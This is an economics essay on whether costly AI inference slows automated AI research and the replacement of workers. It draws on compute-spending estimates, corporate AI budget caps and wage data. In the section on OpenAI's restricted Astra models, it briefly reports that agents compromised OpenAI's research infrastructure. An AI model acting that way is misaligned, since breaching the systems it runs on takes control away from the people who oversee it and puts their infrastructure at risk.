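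The fall in price matters more for the cost objection. The first AI researchers are supposed to be expensive. If they were cheap, research would go nearly five times as fast if labour easily replaces experiments, but less than twice as fast if it doesn't.

People who think experiments will be the bottleneck have good reason to expect slower AI progress, but little reason to care about the price of inference. If they are right, cheap inference would not speed up progress much, so expensive inference cannot cause a long delay.

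### What the spending of four companies can tell us

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that would suggest that compute can replace labour. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

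In the first model, a 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute went with a 2.58% rise in research compute per employee. That elasticity means employees and compute are strong substitutes.

Their second model accounts for the growing size of AI models. If a company has ten times as many chips as before, but its newest model also takes ten times as much compute to train, the company can't run any more experiments at full size. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced research compute with the number of experiments near the size of the company's best models. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

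The two results lead to very different forecasts. Whitfill and Wu consider an AI that can fully replace human researchers. They ask whether growth could become explosive without new chips, as better algorithms let a company run more copies of the AI and those copies find still better algorithms. If the elasticity is above 1, this could happen as long as ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If it is below 1, the fixed supply of experiments caps research effort. Growth would then be explosive only if constant research effort could produce it, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

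Neither estimate is solid, because the companies don't publish how much compute they use for research each year. Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they assumed the same ratio for every company in every year. As they acknowledge in a footnote, this keeps the number of full-size experiments constant in the second model. The cost of each such experiment, however, rose faster than pay. A company that keeps buying the same amount of something as the price rises seems unable to do without it, so the assumption itself pushes the estimate towards zero.

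Later figures cast doubt on the ratio. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of the models it released. That implies more than nine dollars of other R&D compute for each dollar of final training, compared with 33 cents in the earlier paper. The two papers probably differ in what they count as research and what they count as training. A wrong ratio would have little effect on the estimates if it stayed constant, but a ratio that changed over the decade could invalidate them, especially the second.

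The first estimate is also not very robust. Whitfill and Wu got 1.49 (standard error 0.67) when they used only data from 2020 onwards, and 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. Neither figure is clearly different from 1, and 0.89 would make the two inputs complements rather than substitutes, though Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar.

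In a 2026 paper with Cunningham and colleagues, both researchers called the 2025 findings inconclusive. They considered it unsettled, for example, whether the need for experiment compute grows with the size of the AI models a company trains, and the two models differ on this point.

If an experiment a thousandth of the full size is enough for researchers to predict how an idea will work in the finished model, they can run a thousand such experiments with the compute of one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu allow for this but treat researchers' skill at making these predictions as fixed. If AI researchers could learn as much from experiments a tenth as large, they could run ten times as many on the same chips, which would raise the limit on research effort.

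Some improvements may show up only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for the first stage of training have improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for the largest. A company that tested ideas only on small models might miss much of that progress. But people may have found more improvements for large models simply because those were the models they were building and trying to improve.

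### How could a company find out?

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and experiment compute. This would be expensive, though less so if the extra labour came from AI agents. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both.

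Doubling the number of researchers is too small a change to give a good estimate of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. Suppose labour makes up 30% of a team's spending. Under the general formula, doubling the researchers with the same compute would raise output by 18% if the elasticity is 0.5, 23% if it is 1 and 26% if it is 2. No manager could reliably tell these gains apart. With ten times the researchers, the gains would be 37%, 100% and 172%. A company could test this larger change directly with AI agents.

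### Who gets the chips?

In 2024 OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute. Epoch AI estimates that $2 billion of this went to running models, mostly for customers, and $5 billion to R&D, most of it for work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu show that two smaller Chinese companies also used most of their R&D compute for such work.

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
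|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments of various sizes, artificial training data, and models the companies never released. Companies behind the frontier may need fewer experiments, because they can copy what has worked for others. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and the estimates are too uncertain to show whether it holds in general.

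These are shares of spending, and experiments get less computation per dollar than final training runs do. Chips sit idle while researchers find bugs, restart failed jobs or decide what to run next. Agents that do these things quickly could let a company run more experiments on the same chips.

More recent figures are less detailed. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 expenses at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, but Epoch AI doesn't divide this between research and customers. The customers' share had probably grown by late 2025. OpenAI spent $4 billion on inference between August and December, or $800 million a month, while its total compute budget averaged about $1.4 billion a month over the year. The budget was probably above that average by the autumn, so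 the customers' share was probably lower than the ratio of these two monthly figures, but still likely higher than the 29% of 2024.

The most important number for the high-value reply is the share of the research budget that goes to running AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on it, but OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of the company's research compute used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% at most. If it had reached 10% by July, it would have been 0.1% in January.

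This growth doesn't fit the simple model, in which the company spends the same share on AI labour whatever its price. Substitution could explain it, because if the elasticity is above 1, the company will spend a larger share on AI labour as it gets cheaper. But agents also became able to do many tasks they couldn't do before, which would raise the share even if labour and experiments were complements. And when agents take over work from human engineers, the company spends more compute on labour without necessarily giving up any experiments.

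The size of the share also limits how much better agents can speed up research. Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without more chips or people if each extra point on the index raised research effort by at least 15%. Their formula for the actual effect is

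effect of one extra point = γ × S

where S is the share of all R&D spending that goes to running AI researchers, and γ measures how much one point of ability is worth compared with running more copies. Estimates from 2023 put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. If S is 30%, one point raises research effort by only 4.5% to 9%. To reach 15%, a company would have to spend at least half of its R&D budget on AI researchers, and at the lower value of γ even the whole budget would barely be enough.

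The estimates of γ are old, and a company that is still learning to use agents may be spending too little on them, in which case S understates their importance. Cunningham and colleagues separately estimated the effect at 9% per point, based on Anthropic engineers' reports of a fourfold productivity gain. They think even this estimate is probably too high for the period it covers, but they also think the effect has been growing.

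### When OpenAI restricted its best model

OpenAI's restrictions on its Astra models in August 2026 show how quickly researchers can find other uses for chips. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down part of its training system. On 7 August, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, it required researchers to run Astra only in more secure environments. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

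These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of these chips, and that total use fell by only about 2%. So OpenAI does have other uses for its chips, but we don't know how valuable the replacement work was. Researchers might have switched to experiments almost as good as the ones they gave up, or they might have run whatever was ready, in which case OpenAI could have lost a lot of progress even though chip use barely fell.

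The figures also cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. They don't include chips that serve customers or run coding agents. They show that companies can move chips from one kind of training to another, but not that AI labour can replace experiments.

### Can a company simply get more chips?

The simple model holds the budget fixed, which is too pessimistic for a fast-growing company. In the model, tripling the budget triples research output, which would more than make up for a tenfold rise in the price of AI labour. OpenAI's compute budget roughly tripled in one year. Such growth depends on revenue and investors, but a company that has the money can buy chips that others would have used for less valuable work.

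There are plenty of such chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research, training and inference together used only about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. SpaceX, which develops its own AI models, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. The high-value reply would lead us to expect this if those companies can make better use of the chips than SpaceX can.

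In the short run, though, a company is limited to roughly the chips it has already contracted for. In July 2026 OpenAI described a "compute-constrained world" in which demand for models was growing faster than capacity. If every leading company tries to buy more chips at once, part of the extra spending will only raise prices. If the price of chips doubled, a company with a fixed budget would get half as much AI labour and half as many experiments, and its research output would halve.

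### Running more AI researchers on the same chips

A company can also get more research out of its existing chips by reducing the inference each AI researcher needs. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously made several of the improvements that cut the cost of running OpenAI's models. If agents keep doing this, AI researchers will gradually become cheaper to run.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models two ways that AI improves. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of work it does per unit of compute. Expensive inference means low efficiency. Tadepalli treats research tasks as complements, with a best guess of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between them, so the tasks that only people can do limit the gains from automating the others.

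The table applies the formula to a company with 3,000 human researchers. It shows research capacity as a multiple of what those researchers could do alone.

| AI researchers the company's chips can run | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 30,000 | 4.3 | 11 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | About 370 |

When inference is so expensive that the company can run only 300 AI researchers, it has the equivalent of 3,300 researchers whether the AI can do 50% or 90% of tasks. Greater ability helps only once the company can run enough copies to use it.

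The strongest reason to take the cost objection seriously in AI research is that a company may have enough chips to run only a few copies of the AI. The first AI that can do nearly all of a researcher's work might therefore increase the company's research capacity by only a tenth, however much the company values that work.

How long this lasts depends on how fast efficiency improves. Tadepalli's central estimate is about 2.5-fold a year, not counting better hardware. At that rate, AI researchers that start out ten times too expensive would become affordable in two and a half years. Estimates range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year, so the wait could be from about one year to five and a half, though new chips would shorten it.

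Tadepalli also asks whether the process could keep speeding itself up indefinitely without new chips or people. Efficiency would have to more than double each time cumulative research effort doubles, because otherwise each round of improvement takes more research effort than it adds. The central estimate is a 2.1-fold increase, just above that threshold. Capability must also grow fast enough, which it probably does. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different assumptions. They never held in the 20% of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and they held in 85% of the simulations in the fastest 20%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because it depends on the range of assumptions chosen.

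Neither condition includes the initial price of an AI researcher, and Whitfill and Wu's condition doesn't either. A high price makes the loop start slowly, but whether it then speeds up or fizzles out depends on how fast the price falls as research continues.

Tadepalli's model counts only the chips that run AI researchers and deliberately leaves out those needed for experiments and training. Including them could make a self-sustaining acceleration harder to achieve. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, a company could cut the cost of its AI researchers to almost nothing and still lack the chips to test most of their ideas.

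## Does high cost hold back only the replacement of low-paid work?

The high-value reply implies that while AI labour is expensive, employers will use it first for the work they pay most for, and will use it in call centres and back offices only once the price falls. This prediction fits poorly with what employers outside AI research did in 2026. Companies with some of the best-paid engineers in the world limited how much each engineer could spend on AI, while a large bank was using Anthropic's Claude to handle routine emails.

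### From leaderboards to limits

Early in the year, many technology companies wanted their staff to use as much AI as possible. Meta made AI use part of its performance reviews. In March Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, proposed giving software engineers tokens worth about half their base salary, partly to recruit them. An engineer with a base salary of $200,000 would get about $100,000 in tokens a year.

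Landymore (2026) reports in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents Than It’d Cost Them* that some AI bills had already exceeded salaries. Catanzaro's team at Nvidia was one example, though its bill may also cover experiments. Max Linder, a software engineer in Stockholm, guessed that the Claude bill exceeded a salary. A few heavy users elsewhere ran up more than $150,000 a month.

Spending on this scale was rare. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the median customer of Ramp, which provides company payment cards, spent $136 per employee a year on AI. A customer at the 90th percentile spent about $7,300, and one at the 99th spent almost $90,000, which is more than the average American job pays. But many of the biggest spenders are start-ups whose products run on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, so part of their bill pays for serving their own customers and is more like a cost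 of materials than a wage.

Uber became the best-known case of overspending. It ranked teams on a leaderboard to encourage engineers to use AI, and it used up its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. Its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said he was "back to the drawing board" (Bratton, *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets*). Uber then limited every employee to $1,500 a month for each coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026).

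*Tech Giants Ration Premium AI as Company Budgets Hold* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Apple cut some engineers' daily AI allowance from $300 to $200 in October. Many groups outside engineering already had a $100 limit, which Apple plans to reduce to $25 for some teams, according to *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap* (Tilo, 2026). The table converts these limits into yearly amounts, assuming 250 working days and, for Uber, two tools per person.

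| Employer | Limit per person | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, some engineers | $200 a day | $50,000 |
| Uber, two coding tools | $3,000 a month | $36,000 |
| Apple, many other groups | $100 a day | $25,000 |
| Apple, planned for some teams | $25 a day | $6,250 |
| Accenture, central funding for Claude | $29 a month | $348 |

The consulting firm Accenture disputes that its $29 is a strict limit. Staff can charge more to a project's budget if someone authorises it, and some had been spending as much as $1,000 a month (Waterschoot, 2026, *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*).

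Other companies cut back without a fixed limit per person. Tilo reports that Microsoft reduced its internal spending on Claude by more than a third, from a projected bill of over $1 billion a year. Meta expected to spend billions on internal AI use in 2026 and plans to introduce budgets in 2027, according to a memo quoted in Parekh's *AI: Meta steps back from AI 'tokenmaxxing'*. In contrast, the head of engineering at the data company Databricks said in June that the company sets no limit on engineers' AI budgets, according to Zhang Yaqi's Chinese-language article *From "Token Race" to "Token Throttling"* (2026).

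### Why limit something cheaper than an engineer?

Apple's $200 a day pays for an hour and 40 minutes of an engineer's time at $120 an hour. If agents cost Apple what they seem to cost OpenAI, $14 to $57 for work that would take a person an hour, the same $200 buys 3.5 to 14 hours of such work. So the reason Apple limits AI is probably not that it costs more than engineers do.

A more likely reason is that the last dollar of AI use is worth much less than the first, because Apple's engineers, like OpenAI's researchers, don't pay for their own tokens. The first $50 of the day might save two hours and the last $50 might save nothing. According to leaked audio described in 404 Media's *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here*, Accenture found that non-engineers accounted for much of its token use, often for trivial jobs such as turning PDFs into slides.

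Employers also struggled to find the benefit in their results. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect the growing use of Claude Code with more useful features for customers (Fortune (2026)). In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). An hour saved is worth $120 to a company only if it uses the hour for something worth $120 or hires fewer people. The company gains nothing from the tokens it paid for if the engineer spends that hour waiting for a colleague's approval.

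The limits give a rough idea of what ordinary employers will spend. Willison (2026) calculates that Uber's $36,000 limit is about 11% of the $330,000 median pay of its American software engineers. That is far below both Huang's half of base salary and the several times a wage that the first expensive AI workers might cost. In the same month that Apple settled on a limit of $200 a day, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 a day at list prices. Even if OpenAI's own cost was only a fifth of that, $480 a day is more than twice Apple's limit. AI companies seem willing to spend more than other employers of well-paid engineers.

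The 2026 limits apply to AI help for people who remain on the payroll, so the employer pays for both the person and the AI. They don't show what Apple would pay for an AI that could do an engineer's entire job. At $120 an hour, an engineer costs $960 for an eight-hour day, so a company that refuses to spend $300 a day on an assistant for that engineer might be willing to spend $900 a day on a complete substitute.

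### Lawyers and bankers

Law should be a good market for expensive inference, because lawyers charge a lot and mistakes can be costly. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, processed 14 times as many tokens in mid-2026 as six months earlier. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Increases Token Use 14X in Just 6 Months* (2026) argues that lawyers will usually choose an expensive model over a cheap one that makes more mistakes. Harvey's president, Gabe Pereyra, thinks law firms may increasingly pass token costs on to clients, as they already do with other legal technology. If they do, clients' willingness to pay would matter more than the firms'.

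By September, law firms were looking more closely at their AI bills. At ILTACON, a legal technology conference, Mark Babcock of Barnes & Thornburg described lawyers who used "Ferraris to send emails", choosing the most expensive model for the smallest task. *Ferraris for emails* (Engelland, 2026) also reports that Johnny Wong of Littler was glad to pay $2 for an AI-made presentation, but said that hiring people would be cheaper if the whole firm used AI that way.

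The remark can't be literally true of the presentation, since $2 pays for only 36 seconds of a lawyer's time at $200 an hour. It could be true of an agent that runs all night on a task whose results nobody reads, or of a memo that someone regenerates nine times when the second version was good enough.

Tim Fox of Ogletree Deakins said at the same conference that most people were settling on spending about 1% of revenue on AI. For a firm that brings in $1 million per lawyer, that would be $10,000 per lawyer a year, or $40 a working day. So law firms will pay for the best model on an important question, but their total AI spending per lawyer is well below what Apple allows its engineers.

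Banks also buy top models for work at very different levels of pay. *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 are all Anthropic customers. The investment firm Citadel uses Claude for financial modelling, which is highly paid work. Barclays uses it to process about 120,000 client emails a day, a job that would otherwise fall mostly to office staff. The software supplier FIS and Amalgamated Bank project that their Claude agent will cut the time for a money-laundering investigation by about 98%, so a five-hour case would take six minutes. *How banks are looking to tame their growing AI bills* (Place, 2026) reports that other banks have balked at the switch to usage-based pricing.

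### Growth inside OpenAI

OpenAI's staff offer another test, because lawyers, recruiters and support workers there have easy access to the same agents as engineers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) measures how much text Codex and ChatGPT produced for a typical active user in each department, and how that amount grew between November 2025 and June 2026.

| Department | Growth in seven months |
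|---|---|
| Research | 56-fold |
| Customer Support | 32-fold |
| Engineering | 27-fold |
| Legal | 13-fold |

Use grew the most in Research, as the high-value reply predicts, but it grew more than twice as much in Customer Support as in Legal. If pay alone determined the order, Legal would be ahead. These figures are limited evidence about cost because OpenAI doesn't publish each department's starting level, its workers don't pay for their tokens, and support work may simply suit agents better than legal work does.

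Codex has also spread quickly outside OpenAI. Between August 2025 and June 2026, the number of users who aren't developers grew 137-fold among individuals and 189-fold in organisations, though from a very small base, in a product originally meant for programmers. A recruiter who used Codex once in a week counts as much in these figures as an analyst who ran it all day. The growth therefore shows that people in other professions want agents, but it is weak evidence of how much they would pay.

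### How many workers cost more than the AI?

Suppose an AI can do any job, needs no checking, and costs the same per hour for every job. American wage data can then show how many workers it would be cheaper than at $30, $60 or $120 an hour.

The median American job paid $24.51 an hour in May 2025, and the average was $33.54. According to WageDex's *Average Salary in the U.S.*, which uses the same official data, a quarter of jobs paid more than $38.71 an hour and a tenth paid more than $61.81.

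Employers also cover health insurance, pensions, paid leave and payroll taxes. With these added to wages, a worker at the 10th percentile cost $18.90 an hour in March 2026, one at the median $37.01 and one at the 90th percentile $94.96, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Compensation Percentiles*. The average for all workers was $49.46 in June (Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026)).

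The shares in the table are estimates from straight lines between the published points. Above the 90th percentile, they come from an assumed curve in which the number of workers falls as pay rises, at a rate that reproduces the published average.

| Hourly cost of the AI | Workers whose wage is higher | Workers whose full cost is higher | Those workers' share of all labour costs |
|---|---|---|---|
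| $30 | 40% | 62% | 83% |
| $60 | 11% | 24% | 50% |
| $120 | 1–2% | 5% | 17% |

The last column is calculated from the third, and full cost is the comparison that matters to an employer. The numbers could be off by several points, especially in the bottom row. They exclude the self-employed, and the wage column also omits overtime and many bonuses, which matter most for the highly paid.

Even at $120 an hour, the AI would be cheaper than about one in 20 workers, who account for about a sixth of what employers spend on labour. At $60 an hour, it would be cheaper than the workers who account for half of that spending. A developer whose AI could do any job would therefore have a very large market even if the AI cost too much to replace cashiers.

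The AI's high price wouldn't protect low-paid workers for long. If the price halved every year, it would fall from $120 to $30 in two years, and the share of workers the AI could undercut would rise from 5% to 62%.

Inference for some work already costs far less than any price in the table. An agent that costs 3% to 12% as much as a $120-an-hour engineer costs about $4 to $14 an hour. If every job were like the tasks behind those estimates, inference would already be cheaper than over 90% of American workers. Employers haven't replaced those workers, so something other than the price of inference must be preventing it. All three assumptions behind the table are wrong in ways that matter.

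The assumption about checking is the easiest to correct. Lawyers usually check an AI's contracts and clerks usually check its invoices, so checking costs roughly the same fraction of the wage in both jobs. Suppose inference costs $5 an hour and checking takes 20% as long as doing the work. For a clerk who costs $25 an hour, inference and checking together cost $10, or 40% of the human cost. For a lawyer who costs $100 an hour, they cost $25, or 25%. The clerk's work is still more expensive to automate relative to the wage, but the gap is small and shrinks as inference gets cheaper.

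### Harder work can need more inference

The assumption of one price for every job is more important. An employer cares about the cost ratio, and a high wage lowers that ratio only if the AI doesn't need correspondingly more inference. Let w be what the worker costs per hour and c the AI's cost for the same work, and suppose

c = k × w^β

where k is a constant and β measures how steeply inference costs rise with pay. The cost ratio is then

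c / w = k × w^(β−1)

If β is less than 1, expensive workers have the lowest ratios of inference cost to pay, and their work should be replaced first. If β is exactly 1, pay makes no difference to the order. If β is more than 1, low-paid work should be replaced first. For a clerk who costs $25 an hour and whose work needs $5 of inference, the ratio is 20%. The table shows how the ratio changes for a specialist who costs $100.

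| β | Inference for an hour of the specialist's work | Specialist's cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5 | 5% |
| 1 | $20 | 20% |
| 1.5 | $40 | 40% |

The claim that high cost holds back only the replacement of low-paid work assumes that β is well below 1. METR and AISI compare tasks mainly by length, and most of those tasks are technical work with similar pay, so their results don't give a value for β. β probably varies a lot. A lawyer costs several times as much as a support worker, but drafting a standard contract may take an AI hardly more work than drafting a refund email. However, inference costs rose steeply on the hardest Erdős problems, and the top people in many professions are paid to solve problems on which most attempts fail.

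Barclays' emails show how low the ratio can be for ordinary office work. Suppose each email takes a person two minutes and the person costs $37 an hour. Handling 120,000 emails a day would take 4,000 hours and cost about $148,000, or $1.23 per email. If Claude reads and writes 5,000 tokens per email at $10 per million tokens, it costs five cents per email, or $6,000 a day. The time and token figures are invented, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse the conclusion, since Claude could use 20 times as many tokens and still cost less than the staff.

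Employers can also choose a cheaper model for easier work, so using AI for a support worker's job doesn't require paying for the model that helps a scientist. PYMNTS reports that AT&T made some tasks up to 56% cheaper by sending staff queries to less expensive models. According to leaks described in 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive*, companies including Adobe and Atlassian were urging staff to use cheaper models or were restricting access. In these cases, high bills led companies to move routine tasks to cheaper models rather than back to people. But a consultant at ILTACON had seen major companies switch off AI services entirely because the services weren't producing revenue.

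### Work that needs hands

An AI that reads and writes text can't lift a patient or prepare food, however little it costs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) lists home health and personal care aides as the largest American occupation, with 4.3 million jobs, followed by retail salespersons and by fast food and counter workers, with 3.9 million each. Together these are about 8% of the jobs it counts. Eight of the ten largest occupations pay less than average, and the best-paid of those eight is customer service representatives, at $46,590 a year. Software could do much of the work of customer service representatives. The obstacle to replacing care aides and fast food workers is the lack of affordable machines that can do the physical work safely.

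If AI has replaced few low-paid workers, that doesn't show that inference is too expensive for their jobs. Free inference would let a restaurant automate its orders and staff schedules, but somebody would still have to cook and clean. Robots have their own costs, such as motors, repairs and floor space, which don't fall when a model uses fewer tokens.

Physical work also keeps some of the best-paid jobs from being automated first, even if employers would pay the most to automate them. The two best-paid occupations in the data are paediatric surgeons, at $502,050 a year, and cardiologists, at $454,940. A hospital can use AI for billing and for a surgeon's notes and scans before it can automate the surgery itself. Registered nurses, who earn $101,420 on average, and elevator installers, who earn $109,820, also mostly need to be where the patient or the elevator is.

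### Jobs are bundles, and wages are local

Even within one job, tasks differ greatly in value. General and operations managers earn about $65 an hour on average, but a manager may spend the morning arranging meetings and the afternoon deciding whether to close a factory. A cheap model can arrange the meetings, but if the manager could have given that work to an assistant at $25 an hour, it should be valued at $25 an hour rather than $65. The manager's high wage mostly reflects the decision about the factory, which the company would be slowest to hand over to a model.

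Agents can also move work from one job to another. OpenAI found that more than a quarter of what its business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding. Suppose a finance analyst who costs $70 an hour uses an agent to write a script that an engineer would have written for $240. The agent's cost should be compared with the engineer's $240, even though the engineer's job title never appears in the record. If nobody would have written the script because the engineers were too busy, the agent hasn't replaced anyone's work, and its value depends on what the analyst does with the script.

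Wages also vary by place much more than AI prices do. The median job pays about $44 an hour in the District of Columbia and about $14 in Puerto Rico. An AI that costs $20 an hour would be cheaper than the typical worker in the District of Columbia but more expensive than the typical worker in Puerto Rico or in poorer countries. Part of this gap comes from differences in the mix of jobs, but pay for the same job also varies. Elementary school teachers average $97,970 a year in Washington State and $52,300 in Mississippi.

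A company that can buy work from abroad will compare the cost of AI with the foreign wage. If an American firm pays $32 an hour for customer support at home but could get the same service from an overseas contractor for $10, an AI at $20 has no cost advantage over the contractor. Expensive inference would then protect the overseas worker but do little for the American, whose job the firm already had a reason to move. The order in which AI replaces people therefore depends partly on where they live, and a bookkeeper in a rich country may be replaced before a better-qualified accountant in a poor one.

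### An early test of automation costs

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, made one of the first attempts to work out which jobs would be worth paying to automate, whereas most earlier economic research had asked which jobs AI could affect. They studied computer vision (software that interprets images) because its costs were better understood than those of language models.

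For each task that involves looking at something, they estimated how accurate a system would have to be, what kind of system could reach that accuracy, and what it would cost to build and run. They then compared this cost with the wages a firm pays for the task. Automation made economic sense for tasks that account for only 23% of the wages American employers pay for vision tasks. Most of the remaining wages went to tasks that a machine could do but that people did more cheaply.

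One of their examples is a small bakery with five bakers who earn $48,000 each. Checking the ingredients by eye takes about 6% of their working time, so the most a vision system could save is

5 × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400 a year

Building and maintaining a specialized system costs far more than the $2,880 a year it could save per baker, but a chain with 1,000 bakers could save up to $2.88 million a year. A clinic with one specialist who earns $400,000 and spends 30% of the time looking at images could save at most $120,000 a year. If a system cost $500,000 a year, the bakery chain would buy it and the clinic wouldn't, although the specialist earns more than eight times as much as a baker. When most of the cost is fixed, the number of people doing the same task can matter more than their wage.

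Since then, general-purpose models that can interpret images have removed much of this fixed cost. A firm can send a photo to a model and pay for the tokens, without collecting its own training data or hiring engineers to build a system. Svanberg and colleagues expected that selling AI as a service to many firms would make more tasks worth automating, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now sell it this way at large scale. Their 23% estimate is therefore probably too low for the same tasks today, and it does not cover office work or agents that can fail halfway through a long project.

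If the bakery sent a model 100 photos a day at one cent each, it would pay $365 a year, about 2.5% of the $14,400 it could save in theory. In practice, a baker looks at the flour while pouring it, which is faster than taking a photo. Even if inference cost almost nothing, the bakery would still have the same five bakers, and they would work slightly more slowly, unless it also bought a camera and a machine that could throw away the bad flour.

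## Which AI timelines would expensive inference still delay?

Expensive inference delays an event only if cheaper inference would bring it sooner, so it isn't what protects the five bakers' jobs. The length of the delay differs between the three milestones. Economy-wide automation depends directly on price, automated AI research depends on how many automated researchers a company's chips can run, and AI that surpasses experts in every field depends on both.

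### Automating the whole economy

Ord concluded from rising hourly costs that real-world use of AI agents would increasingly lag METR's trend. There may also be too few chips to replace everyone, no matter how much people are willing to pay.

Doing the office work of 100 million people would take about 25 million AIs, since an AI that runs day and night works the weekly hours of about four full-time workers. If one $30,000 chip can match a human brain, as Shulman assumed, the chips would cost $750 billion. That is less than the $895.4 billion that Anthropic alone has committed, almost all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026). But if each AI needed a hundred chips, the chips would cost $75 trillion, more than half of the world's annual output.

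Buyers with high-value work may be able to afford expensive inference, but that does not relieve this chip shortage. If a bank outbids an insurer for a chip, the bank's work gets done and the insurer's has to wait. At Tadepalli's central estimate of a 2.5-fold efficiency gain each year, going from a hundred chips per AI to one would take five years.

### Automating AI research

In autumn 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set the March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher and a September 2026 target for an AI research intern, The Information reported at the time. OpenAI considers the intern target met because its agents can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

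Neither target limits what the system can cost to run. OpenAI could meet the 2028 target with a system so expensive that the company could afford to run only a few hundred copies, which would add only about a tenth to the research capacity of a 3,000-person staff. Expensive inference would therefore reduce the milestone's impact more than it would delay the milestone.

A company can get past this stage sooner than falling AI prices alone would allow, because it can buy more chips as well as use them better. OpenAI's compute budget roughly tripled in 2026. If that continued and efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year, the same share of its chips could run 7.5 times as many AI researchers each year. OpenAI would then go from 300 copies to 3,000 in about 14 months. An ordinary employer would wait two and a half years for a tenfold fall in price, because OpenAI's bigger budget doesn't make tokens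 cheaper for anyone else.

### Surpassing experts in every field

A system can pass this milestone at almost any price. For example, a company could run its AI for 10,000 hours in each of 1,000 fields, at $1,000 an hour. The demonstration would cost $10 billion, about as much as OpenAI's customers paid it between July and September 2026. If ten million professionals then each used the system for 2,000 hours a year, the bill would be $20 trillion a year. Hardly anyone could afford to use the system at that price, even though it had passed the milestone.

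Building such a system will take longer if a company can run only a few AI researchers. Some fields also have delays that more inference can't remove. For example, even if an AI designs better drugs than any chemist, those drugs still have to go through clinical trials.

### Can expensive AI researchers make themselves cheaper?

OpenAI expects automated research to "bring down the cost of advanced intelligence". If it does, an expensive early stage will partly cure itself. The effect is easy to estimate with the earlier formula for research output, again with an exponent of 0.3 for AI labour. If c₀ is the starting price of an AI researcher and c is the current price, then

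pace of efficiency gains = ordinary pace × (c₀ / c)^0.3

The ordinary pace is again 2.5-fold a year. The last column of the table also assumes that ideas become harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency beyond the ordinary trend halves the pace.

| Fall in price needed | Years without the feedback | Years with the feedback | Years with the feedback and harder ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
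| 10-fold | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 100-fold | 5.0 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 1,000-fold | 7.5 | 3.2 | 5.7 |

If AI starts out ten times too expensive, the feedback saves only five to eight months. It matters more when AI starts out a hundred times too expensive, because most of the acceleration comes after the price has fallen a long way.

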